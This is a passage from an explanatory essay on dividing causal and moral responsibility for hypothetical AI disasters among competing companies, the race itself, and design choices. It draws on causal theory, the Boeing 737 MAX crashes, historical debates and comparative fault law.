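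The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Sempere quotes, replied that this works only while both decisions are still open. If one donor has already paid for the joint project, the second can add either 15 units or 10, and following the Shapley value would mean choosing 10. A legislator may be in the second donor's position if developers have already committed to a technology. With no residual risk, calming the race would then remove all 80 points of risk, although the Shapley share of incentives is 62.5%. With a residual risk of 90%, it would remove only 8 points out of 98, although the Shapley share of incentives is 14%.

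## Responsibility when any one of several actors would have been enough

Any company in a dangerous race can excuse itself by saying that if it does not build the technology, someone else will. The but-for test seems to support this. Suppose five AI companies deploy similar systems in the same week, any one of which is enough to cause a disaster, and the disaster happens. Each company can truthfully say that the disaster would have happened without it. As with the spark and the lightning that hit the timber together, the but-for test counts none of the five as a cause, even though the disaster would not have happened if all of them had held back.

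A company can also make this excuse when it is the only one to deploy but a rival would be ready to do so a few months later. By the but-for test, the company made no difference to whether a disaster ever happened, but it did cause the disaster that actually occurred. The few months' delay might also have given someone time to find the flaw.

The excuse that someone else would have built the system anyway is sometimes false. If the race is a stag hunt, a rival that trusted the company to hold back might have done so too. A company that offers this excuse may also mean that it builds more safely than its replacement would. That is a claim to have reduced the risk rather than to have made no difference, and it requires evidence about the replacement.

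### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The legal scholars Hart and Honoré described a better test for overdetermination, and Richard Wright developed it. It is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it, the test has three steps:

1. List the events that actually happened.
2. Choose a set of them that was enough to produce the harm.
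3. Take the suspected cause out of the set. If the remaining events are not enough, the suspect is a cause.

For the first of the five companies, the set could contain its deployment and the poorly defended computer networks that its system attacked. Together these were enough for the disaster, but the networks alone would have done no harm. The first company is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other four. This reasoning works because each set leaves out the other companies' deployments, even though they happened.

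Wright's test has trouble when one cause acts before another can. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause as well as David. Wright replied that the poison could be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern objected that the poisoning and the drinking are sufficient without that condition, since Pamela dies either way, and that the test never defines "sufficient". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2021) later showed that a formal definition by Beckers and Vennekens amounts to Wright's test plus a requirement that the cause make a difference.

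### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl start with a model, which lets them avoid the word "sufficient". The analyst lists the variables that matter and writes an equation for how each one depends on the others. In the five-company example, each company has a variable that is 1 if it deploys and 0 if it doesn't. The disaster variable equals the largest of the five if any one deployment is enough, and the smallest if all five are necessary.

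In outline, an event caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The analyst can set some of the other variables so that the outcome depends on the event. With those settings, the outcome must still occur whenever the event does, even if the analyst returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous. If Suzy breaks a bottle by throwing a rock, and sneezes as she throws, the cause is the throw and not the throw plus the sneeze.

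To test whether the first company is a cause, we set the other four to 0. The disaster then depends on the first company alone, so that company is a cause. The same test shows that each of the others is a cause too.

The second half of condition 2 deals with cases like the poisoned tea. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. If we remove Suzy's throw, whether the bottle breaks seems to depend on Billy's. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. When we restore that fact, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause. In the same way, if one company's system had already shut down the power grid when a second company's equally dangerous system reached it, only the first company caused the blackout, though the second was just as reckless. A rival that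 was ready to deploy but never did fails condition 1.

The result depends on the model. If the analyst leaves out whose rock hit the bottle, Billy becomes a cause too. The options open to each party also matter. In an example of Wright's, one factory discharges 15 units of waste and another 13, and 14 units are enough to injure someone. If the first factory could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second made no difference and is not a cause. If the first could have discharged 4 units, the second is a cause, because its 13 units would then have decided the outcome. For AI, the analyst would have to ask whether the larger company could have limited its release to a few customers or had to choose between full release and none. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which model better describes the world.

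### How far each company was from being decisive

So far, every company is either a cause or not. Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on what the actor does. Anyone who is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

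The table applies the formula to five companies that all deploy.

| Deployments necessary for a disaster | Others that must hold back to make one company decisive (k) | Degree of each company | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The degrees add up to 1 only in the top row, so they are not causal shares. The Shapley value would give each company 20% in every row.

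The degree is still useful because its denominator, k + 1, is in this example the number of companies, including the one in question, that would have had to hold back to prevent the disaster. Chockler and Halpern use the same idea to measure how well a computer system tolerates faults. If three components can each do a job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive two failures. Similarly, a degree of 1/5 means that the disaster would have happened even if four companies had held back.

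A company that deploys may argue that a rival would have done so anyway, but this excuse never lowers its degree of responsibility to 0. Suppose there is one such rival, which did not in fact deploy. If we hold that fact fixed, the disaster depends on the company, which has a degree of 1. An analyst might object that holding it fixed is unrealistic, since the rival would have deployed if the company hadn't. We then have to suppose that the rival was not ready, which is one change and lowers the degree to 1/2.

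Halpern admits that the formula is naive. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them between two candidates, another voter has one vote, and both support the winner. The small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the single vote would be decisive if the large voter made one change and split the block evenly. Halpern suggests several alternatives, including counting how many of the possible changes would make the single vote decisive. Only one of the 1,000 other ways to cast the large block would, which gives the small voter 1/1,000. An analyst comparing a start-up with a company that has a billion users would get very different answers from these two rules.

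There is some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly as Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) describes experiments on team contests, such as a cooking show in which a team succeeds if any member scores highly. Participants rated each successful member as less of a cause when three did well than when only one did, and the formula closely predicted their ratings. The formula could still be wrong, because these common intuitions could be mistaken.

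### What the company knew

Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet and nine have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullet. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. It would be strange to blame them so differently, since they all knew and did the same things. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the actor considered possible, weighted by their probabilities. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

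Suppose each of the five companies thinks their systems may share a flaw that would make any one deployment enough to cause a disaster. The table gives the degree of blame for a company that deploys.

| Company's estimate that the flaw exists | What it expects its four rivals to do | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All deploy | 1% |
| 60% | All deploy | 12% |
| 60% | Even chance that all deploy or all hold back | 36% |
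| 60% | All hold back | 60% |

The excuse has some force here, because a company that is certain its rivals will deploy gets a fifth as much blame as one that expects them to wait. But it could get the same reduction by persuading itself that its rivals are reckless, or by avoiding tests that might reveal the flaw. Chockler and Halpern note that courts often care about what an actor should have known. If a drug kills a patient because of high blood pressure that the doctor didn't check for, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have checked. If a standard test would have raised a company's estimate from 5% to 60%, the company's blame should arguably be 12% rather than 1%. The heads of several leading companies also publicly called for slower development in September 2026, which made it harder for any of them to claim certainty that the others would never wait.

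Investigators would need records of the company's test results and its forecasts about rivals. Halpern warns that corporations often try to hide what they knew by deleting emails. Even with complete records, the number would not be a moral verdict, because the definition is designed to exclude the actor's intentions and alternatives.

### The two assassins

The formula gives each company less responsibility when any one deployment is enough than when all are necessary. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, asks whether this is right, using two versions of a case in which two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same victim. In the first version, either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy, and only the two bullets together are fatal. The assassins' intentions and actions are the same in both versions.

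Someone who thinks only intentions matter will hold the assassins equally responsible whether either bullet was enough to kill the victim or both were necessary. Bernstein rejects this answer because it separates responsibility from what people actually cause. Someone who thinks of causation as supplying force or energy may say each assassin is more responsible when either bullet was enough, because each supplied all the force needed to kill instead of half. But someone who thinks of causation as making a difference will say each is more responsible when both bullets were necessary, since either assassin could then have saved the victim by not shooting. Chockler and Halpern's formula fits this last view, giving each assassin a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if either bullet was enough and 1 if both were necessary.

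Bernstein does not choose between force and difference-making, but offers examples that favour difference-making. In one, five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children, and one refuses. That soldier seems to be the hero, because the refusal alone saves the children. A company in the bottom row of the table of five deployments would be in the same position, so it could not use the excuse. By contrast, if 100 assassins press buttons and any one button fires a fatal missile, many people feel that each assassin is less responsible because there are so many.

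*Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* instead holds that two assassins are each fully responsible for a death that either bullet would have caused. None of these answers reduces an assassin's responsibility to zero, but they have different implications for luck. The number of deployments needed to cause a disaster depends on the technology and on the world's defences, which no single company controls. If responsibility follows causal contribution, a company's responsibility depends partly on these factors. Bernstein calls this dependence "proportionality luck".

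### Does causation come in degrees?

The puzzle assumes that one cause can contribute more than another, which some philosophers and lawyers deny. In *Cause and Context*, Kaiserman (2016) quotes Wright, who says causation "is not a matter of degree", and Braham and van Hees, who call causal efficacy "a difference in degree". Kaiserman thinks both sides are partly right. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it because her arms are longer. Similarly, when drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a car crash, one can contribute more to causing it than the other.

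Measuring the contributions is harder. In Kaiserman's main example, a committee votes unanimously not to replace old equipment, which later injures a worker. The chair has two votes and the three other members have one each, so three votes make a majority. The table compares three measures.

| Measure | Chair | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
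| Number of the four smallest winning groups that include the person (Braham and van Hees) | 3 | 2 |
| Contribution when the chair and one member form a majority (Kaiserman) | 58% | 42% |

Kaiserman's figures are based on how close each vote came to being enough alone. If the others vote at random, the motion passes 87.5% of the time when the chair supports it and 62.5% of the time when a given member does. Dividing each percentage by their sum gives 58% for the chair and 42% for the member.

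Sceptics take this variety as a reason to give up on degrees of causation. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio imagines a dish made mostly of black beans, though any beans would do, with a little cilantro, which nothing can replace. The beans are closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro is closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) adds that we can usually measure something else instead. If one person's waste pollutes a lake more than another's, we can say that the first person caused more pollution without saying that they were more of a cause.

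Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that rival theories of ethics also disagree about which acts are right, yet few philosophers conclude that rightness is an illusion. Illari and colleagues argue that degrees of causation can be useful without a single correct measure, because scientists often face dozens of causes and have to decide which to study. But Illari and colleagues agree with the sceptics that these degrees can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. An analyst who reports a degree of causation should therefore name the measure and not present the result as a share of moral responsibility.

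Sartorio's conflict is less serious for a comparison between competition and AI design. If there are only two causes and we know the risk with each alone, removing the one that does more harm alone also prevents more harm, because only the other remains. The conflict returns if one cause has substitutes. A dangerous training method is like the black beans if developers would replace it with another equally dangerous one. Baron and colleagues limit their objection to particular events and find it plausible that one kind of cause can be stronger than another in general, for example that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. Their objection is therefore a bigger problem for dividing responsibility for one actual disaster than for estimating how far a rule would reduce the risk.

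### Blaming the race

The formula applies to any variable in a model, even one that represents lightning, so it can assign a degree of responsibility to competition. Suppose all five companies deployed only because of competitive pressure. The disaster would not have happened without that pressure, so competition has a degree of 1. Each company had a degree of 1/5 in the model without competition, but this does not necessarily mean that competition was five times as responsible.

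That conclusion is wrong because the degrees aren't shares, and also because adding competition to the model as a cause raises each company's degree of responsibility to 1/2. Removing the competitive pressure is a single change that stops the other four companies from deploying. If the remaining company deploys anyway, the disaster depends on it alone.

The degree of blame is an average over an actor's beliefs, so it doesn't apply to competition, because a system of incentives has no beliefs. Companies have beliefs informed by test results and forecasts about their rivals. Investors who demand speed and legislators who reject a common rule also have beliefs about what will follow, so we can ask how far each of these actors is to blame.

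*Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of someone who deliberately tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink. The tempter is responsible for some of the resulting harm, but this does not reduce the drinker's responsibility. The article also warns that people often treat responsibility as a fixed total, and blame one party less once they find another to blame. Readers who learn that a race caused a disaster may therefore excuse the companies too readily. The companies also create the pressure they complain about, since each one's readiness to deploy gives the other four a reason to hurry.

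Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, conditions held fixed as background can't be causes, so competition between companies can count as a cause only if the analyst lets it vary. A court judging one company could hold competition fixed, because the company could not have ended it alone. A legislature can change the rules under which the companies compete, so it should let competition vary.

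## Weighing causes along a chain of events

Competition leads companies to build and release AI systems that might break into a power grid. Design is then a mediator between competition and the disaster. The usual ways of dividing a risk among its causes go wrong here because they assume that the causes don't affect each other.

Suppose that intense competition raises the chance that a company chooses a risky design from 20% to 80%, and that a risky design raises the chance of a disaster from 10% to 50%. Competition has no other effect. The risk of disaster is then 42% when competition is intense (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 18% when it is mild (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1).

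Shapley values calculated from these figures attribute all of the 40-point difference in risk to design and none to competition, because the risk is 50% with the risky design and 10% with the safer one, whether competition is calm or intense. Yet calming the competition would remove 24 points of risk. The calculation leaves out this effect because it varies competition while holding the design fixed, and competition raises the risk only by influencing the design.

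The opposite mistake is to attribute all the risk to competition because it comes first in the chain. A fifth of companies would choose the risky design even under little competitive pressure, and some disasters would happen even with the safer design.

### The product rule

After a disaster, an investigator wants to know whether it would have happened without the competition. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies under intense competition, 800 choose the risky design and 400 of those have a disaster. If the 800 had used the safer design, 80 of them would have had a disaster anyway, so the risky design was necessary for 320 of the 400 disasters, or 80%. In calm conditions only 200 companies would have chosen the risky design, so competition was necessary for three quarters of the 800 choices. Competition was therefore necessary for three quarters of the 320 disasters, which is 240, or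 60% of the 400.

The same calculation takes three lines:

- design necessary for the disaster: 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8
- competition necessary for the design: 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75
- competition necessary for the disaster: 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, proved that the probability that the first event in a chain was necessary for the last is the product of the probabilities for each link. This holds for a chain of any length, provided that each event affects only the next. The probability therefore falls quickly as links are added. With five links at 90% each, it is only 59%.

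The 80% and the 60% aren't shares, as a count of the 400 disasters makes clear.

| What happened | Disasters | Was the design necessary? | Was the competition necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition led to the risky design, which led to the disaster | 240 | Yes | Yes |
| The company would have chosen the risky design anyway, and it led to the disaster | 80 | Yes | No |
| The disaster would have happened even with the safer design | 80 | No | No |

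The 240 disasters in the top row count towards both percentages. No row has competition without design, because in this example competition acts only through design. In such a chain, the earlier cause can't be more likely to be necessary than the later one.

An investigator who doesn't know how dangerous the design was can still put an upper limit on the probability that competition caused the disaster through it. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, pointed out that the link from the first cause to the mediator is enough to set this limit. Here the limit is 75%, because there is a 25% chance that the company would have chosen the same design without competition.

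### What the 60% takes for granted

The 60% figure depends on strong assumptions, including that competition affects risk only through AI design. If hurried companies also skip tests, the figure is too low.

The calculation also assumes that neither cause ever prevents harm. Suppose the companies that choose the risky design in calm conditions would switch to the safer one under pressure. The percentage of companies choosing the risky design in each condition would be the same as before, but every company that chose it under pressure would have done so because of the pressure, so the 75% would become 100%. The 80% would also become 100% if the risky design prevented all the disasters that the safer one causes. When an analyst can't rule out such cases, the formulas of Dawid and colleagues give a range from 60% to 100%.

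Finally, the two links must be independent. Companies that choose a risky design only under pressure might be more careful and handle it better. Of the 320 disasters that needed the risky design, up to 200 could have happened at the 200 companies that would have chosen it anyway. Competition would then have been necessary for only 120 of the 400 disasters, or 30%. If none of the 320 happened at those companies, the figure would be 80%. Even a randomized experiment can't check this assumption, because nobody can observe the same company under calm and intense competition at the same time.

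An analyst who can't defend these assumptions should report a range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how a computer can search for the lowest and highest probabilities that fit the available data, including data on a mediator.

### Direct and indirect effects

Now suppose competition also causes harm directly, by hurrying companies into releasing systems before they finish testing. The table gives the new chances of a disaster. As before, 20% of companies choose the risky design in calm conditions and 80% do under intense competition.

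| | Safer design | Risky design |
|---|---|---|
| Calm competition | 10% | 50% |
| Intense competition | 20% | 80% |

The overall risk is 18% when competition is calm and 68% when it is intense. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined several effects that an analyst could calculate from such a table:

- The total effect is the full difference, 50 points.
- The natural direct effect is what competition adds if each company keeps the design it would have chosen in calm conditions. The risk is then 32%, so the effect is 14 points.
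- The natural indirect effect comes from leaving competition calm but giving each company the design it would have chosen under intense competition. The risk is then 42%, so the effect is 24 points.
- The controlled direct effect is what competition adds if everyone has to use the same design. It is 10 points with the safer design and 30 with the risky one.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 38 of the 50 points. The other 12 arise only when hurried testing and the extra risky designs occur together.

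The right figure depends on the decision. A legislator who plans to ban the risky design needs the 10-point figure, which measures the harm competition would still do after the ban. A legislator who can only stop competition from influencing the choice of design would reduce the risk from 68% to 32%, and one who can only stop it from shortening the tests would reduce the risk to 42%.

After a disaster with the risky design, an investigator can use the formulas of Rubinstein and colleagues to separate the two paths. There is a 75% chance that competition was necessary for the disaster. The chance that it did its harm through the design is (1 − 0.2/0.8) × (1 − 0.2/0.8), or 56%, and the remaining 19% is the chance that it did so directly. The calculation again assumes independence and that neither cause prevents harm.

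Direct and indirect effects can also work against each other. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots too. Competition could be similar if it makes companies rush but also makes them fix unreliable products to keep their customers. If rushing added 10 points of risk and the fixes removed 6, the total effect would be 4 points, and the "shares" would be 250% and −150%. Kawakami and Tian (2024), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, warned that proportions of an effect may make no sense for this reason. They proposed counting only the cases in which the cause was decisive and working out what proportion of those depended on each path. These proportions are never negative and always add up to 100%.

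### When design changes the incentives

AI design can be a cause of competition as well as a result of it. In Nielsen's account, ChatGPT's success helped start the current AI race.

Suppose a risky design sells so well that it raises the chance of intense competition two years later from 20% to 60%. Competition is then the mediator between this design and the next one, which it affects as in the first example. Average effects multiply along a chain just as the probabilities do, so the early design adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or nearly 10 percentage points, to the later risk, in addition to the 40 points it adds to the risk at the time.

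Feedback therefore increases the benefit of acting early. Calming the competition at the start would remove the original 24 points and nearly 6 more from the later risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes illustrate how competition can work through design, and how difficult it is to measure each link in practice.

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on a 1960s design. The engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

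Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, which would have taken time and money. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Mentioning MCAS, the new software that could move the tail by itself, might have led regulators to require the training, and Boeing had references to the software removed from the pilots' manual. In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX by amending the certificate of the original 737, as it had for earlier versions. The agency relied partly on Boeing employees it had authorized to check the work on its behalf.

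The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the two crashes that followed. In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to switch off the power to the controls that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had done this. The next day the same thing happened to a crew without this advice. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people.

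The same aircraft, with the same software and faulty sensor, flew safely the day before the fatal flight, so this combination wasn't enough to cause a crash. What the crew knew also mattered. The table applies the but-for test to the links in the chain.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| MCAS acts only if both sensors agree | Neither crash, since one sensor was wrong each time |
| Pilots learn about MCAS and practise in a simulator | Crashes less likely, since a crew with good advice survived |
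| Airlines accept simulator training from the start | Boeing has less reason to say little about MCAS |
| Boeing has no rival | Uncertain, since Boeing might have kept selling the older 737 or fitted the new engines anyway |

The evidence is weaker towards the bottom of the table, where the incentives are. Boeing's rivalry with Airbus affected the crashes through at least two paths, the design of the aircraft and the training of its pilots. Competition may have been necessary for the MAX to take the form it did, but Boeing could still have used both sensors, as it did when it redesigned the software after the crashes. Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo had no such crashes, though that aircraft had more room under its wings for large engines.

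Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes listed several causes and didn't divide the blame into percentages. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee's main factors included production pressures, faulty assumptions about design and performance, and a culture of concealment. Production pressure may have led to some of the faulty assumptions, so these factors can't be treated as shares of a total. Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the single sensor and the missing information about MCAS, but also the badly calibrated replacement sensor, the incomplete maintenance record and the crew's handling of the emergency.

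The main disagreement was over the pilots. Ethiopian investigators blamed the second crash on MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the Ethiopians had neglected the crew's performance, since the correct procedures would have let the pilots recover. The Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault in the sensor, while the Americans thought a bird had probably hit it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure defended both crews as mostly experienced. Each captain had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, although the Ethiopian first officer had flown them for only 207.

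Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's Democratic staff replied in their report that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months proved that the rules were flawed. Both sides could be right about compliance and still disagree about the cause, because Boeing and the FAA compared the certification with the existing rules, while the staff compared it with better ones.

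### Imagining a cause away

Historians face the same problem with less evidence, since they can't repeat a war with one cause removed. In a 1906 essay, the sociologist Max Weber proposed that they imagine the cause absent or different, then use general knowledge of how people and institutions behave to judge whether events would have changed in the respects that matter. He considered the battle of Marathon, in which Athens defeated a Persian army in 490 BC, important because a Persian victory might have put Greek culture under religious control, since Persia had ruled through local priests elsewhere. By contrast, the shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848 mattered little if the city was so tense that another incident would soon have started a revolution.

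Weber, drawing on Johannes von Kries, also distinguished causes that tend to produce an outcome in many circumstances from those that produce it only through an unusual coincidence. If a coachman falls asleep and takes the wrong road, and lightning then kills his passenger, his falling asleep may be a but-for cause of the death, but it doesn't generally make death by lightning more likely.

Northcott (2008) made the same kind of comparison in *Weighted Explanations in History*, using the measure of strength he had applied to genes and fertilizer. He rejected the common belief that underlying causes matter more than recent ones. The historian A. H. M. Jones had argued that barbarian invasions did more than internal decay to bring down Rome, partly because the invasions had caused some of the decay. Northcott replied that an earlier cause in a chain isn't necessarily stronger than a later one.

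The product rule supports Northcott. In the first example above, competition adds 24 points of risk and the risky design adds 40. Along a single chain, an earlier cause cannot have a larger average effect than a later one, because each extra link multiplies the effect by at most 1.

Those who call competition the root cause of AI risk can reply that it affects every company at once. Suppose five companies each face the risks in that example, and their disasters are independent. Easing competition would reduce the chance of at least one disaster from 93% to 63%. If one company had the risky design, persuading it to switch would reduce the chance only from 94% to 90%, because the risks at the other four would stay the same. In this case, competition matters more than any one company's design because it affects all five companies, not because it comes first in the chain.

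The ranking of causes can also depend on the period considered. Northcott imagines that a richer middle class develops a stronger belief in political rights, which leads to democratic reform. A change in beliefs might explain why reform came this year rather than next, since a change in wealth would take longer to have an effect. But wealth might explain why reform came at all, because beliefs without economic support would fade. Similarly, if an AI disaster happened in 2028, one company's release decision might explain why it happened then rather than in 2029, while competition might explain why one happened before 2040.

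Northcott also distinguishes importance from necessity. A cause that raises the chance of an event from 0 to 10% is necessary for it, but a cause that raises the chance from 10% to 90% is more important, even though the event could happen without it.

### Railway timetables and the First World War

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". In *War by Timetable* (1969), he argued that the leaders of 1914 meant to threaten one another, not start a general war. But each army depended on detailed plans for moving millions of men by train, and a country that delayed risked being attacked before it was ready. Germany's plan also required its army to invade Belgium and defeat France before turning on Russia, so German mobilization led almost at once to an invasion.

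The best-known evidence for this view is a conversation on 1 August 1914. The Kaiser, who had been led to think that Britain might keep France out of the war, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. General von Staab, a German railway expert, later published a detailed argument that the railways could have moved the army east.

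Critics put more weight on political decisions. Fritz Fischer had argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a general war to gain power in Europe. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argued that the politicians understood that mobilizing would probably mean war. On this view, the politicians didn't lose control to their generals. Russia mobilized because its leaders already thought war was almost unavoidable. Austria had also decided to attack Serbia, with German support, before any great power's timetable forced anyone to hurry.

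In one of Northcott's examples, a government has 30 possible policies, and the threat that investors will withdraw their money rules out the five most radical. A minister then picks one of the other 25. The threat explains why the policy isn't radical, and the minister's choice explains why it is this moderate policy rather than another. Similarly, Germany's war plan in 1914 ruled out a war against Russia alone. The plan helps explain why a quarrel in the Balkans led to fighting in Belgium within days, but not why Austria attacked Serbia or why Germany promised its support.

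The timetables were also a mediator. Germany planned to attack France first because France and Russia were allies, and generals had worked on the plan for years with little political supervision. If another plan would have let the Kaiser stop or limit the war, the timetables were a strong cause of how far it spread. But the older rivalry and the governments that accepted such a plan were causes too. A historian who asks what would have happened without the timetables has to specify whether Germany would have had a slower plan, a plan for the eastern front alone, or no plan at all.

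### The unusual cause and the latest one

People are often too quick to blame whatever was unusual, such as the spark that started a fire in a timber yard. Looking for the unusual helps them find out what changed, but it also leads them to overlook dangerous conditions that are always present. If every AI company is in a race, people will treat the race as background and blame a catastrophe on the company that used a strange training method.

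People also give more weight to the latest cause. The psychologists Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram (1990) asked people about a game in which two players each toss a coin and both win money if the coins match. The first player gets heads and the second tails. Most people expected the second player to feel guiltier, although the tosses contributed equally. One explanation is that people notice when the chance of success changes. It stayed at 50% after the first toss and fell to zero after the second. In a long chain, the last person to act may similarly seem to have decided an outcome that earlier decisions had already made likely.

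Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, observed that people also tend to regard a cause as lesser or peculiar if its effect depended on circumstances that could easily have been different. Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws the rock, and the bottle breaks. The scratch made a difference, but only because of an odd promise, so it seems a strange thing to blame. Woodward denied that the number of steps alone explains this. A shooting causes death by damaging the heart and depriving the brain of oxygen, yet the connection remains reliable however many steps a doctor lists.

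Competition works through many decisions that people could have made differently, so it can look like a weak cause. It is a weak cause if the disaster depended on one engineer's unlucky choice, but not if rivals would have pushed the company towards some other dangerous choice. An analyst can test which is true by changing details of the story, such as the engineer, the deadline and the training method, and checking how often competition still leads to a disaster.

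Several other habits guard against choosing a cause by instinct. Before discussing blame, an investigator can draw the whole chain, including conditions that have been present for years. The investigator should state an alternative to each cause and judge all the causes by their effect on the same outcome over the same period. The investigator can also ask someone from a different setting what looks strange. An aviation engineer might take competition for granted but be surprised that an AI company released a system whose inner workings it didn't understand.

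Investigators should also look for evidence in the middle of the chain. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which each domino has a 99.5% chance of falling if the one before it falls and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. If we know only that someone knocked over the first domino and that the last has fallen, the probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 46.1%. Finding the second domino down raises that minimum only to 46.3%, because it was almost certain to have fallen. Finding the middle one down raises the minimum to 50.1%. If the middle one is still standing, the first can't have caused the last to fall. In an AI disaster, the evidence from the middle of the chain might be the record of the meeting at which a company chose its training method. If the company made that choice before it had any rivals and never reconsidered it, competition can't have contributed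 to the disaster by causing that choice.

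## How courts divide fault between users, products and companies

The investigators of the 737 MAX crashes could list the causes without weighing them, but a jury that awards damages often has to assign each party a percentage of the fault. Most American states use this rule, called comparative fault. The percentages add up to 100 and determine who pays.

Suppose a speeding driver with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian who crossed against the lights, and the pedestrian loses $100,000. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the driver, 30% to the maker of the brakes and 20% to the pedestrian, who can therefore claim $80,000. Under an older rule, which a handful of states still use, a pedestrian with any share of the fault would get nothing. If the driver has no money, the pedestrian collects only $30,000 under several liability, because each party owes only its own percentage. Under joint and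 several liability, the brake maker owes the full $80,000 and has to try to recover the driver's part.

Jurors get no formula for choosing the percentages, and they don't have to say how they weighed causation against blame. If more care by any one of the three would have prevented the accident, all three pass the but-for test equally, so the difference between 50% and 20% would come largely from blame.

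### Comparing a product with a safer one

A company can be at fault for the way it designed a product. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of the carmaker Tesla, describes two tests that Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

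The risk-utility test requires the plaintiff to name an alternative design, and the jury can't compare a real car with a perfect one. Florida law also requires the jury to judge the design by what engineers knew when the company made the product. The same standard would rule out comparing today's AI training methods with a method that never fails.

A reasonable alternative doesn't have to be common. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecast, but few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If courts treated the industry's custom as the standard, a race that made every company less careful would also lower the standard they are held to.

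### Benavides v. Tesla

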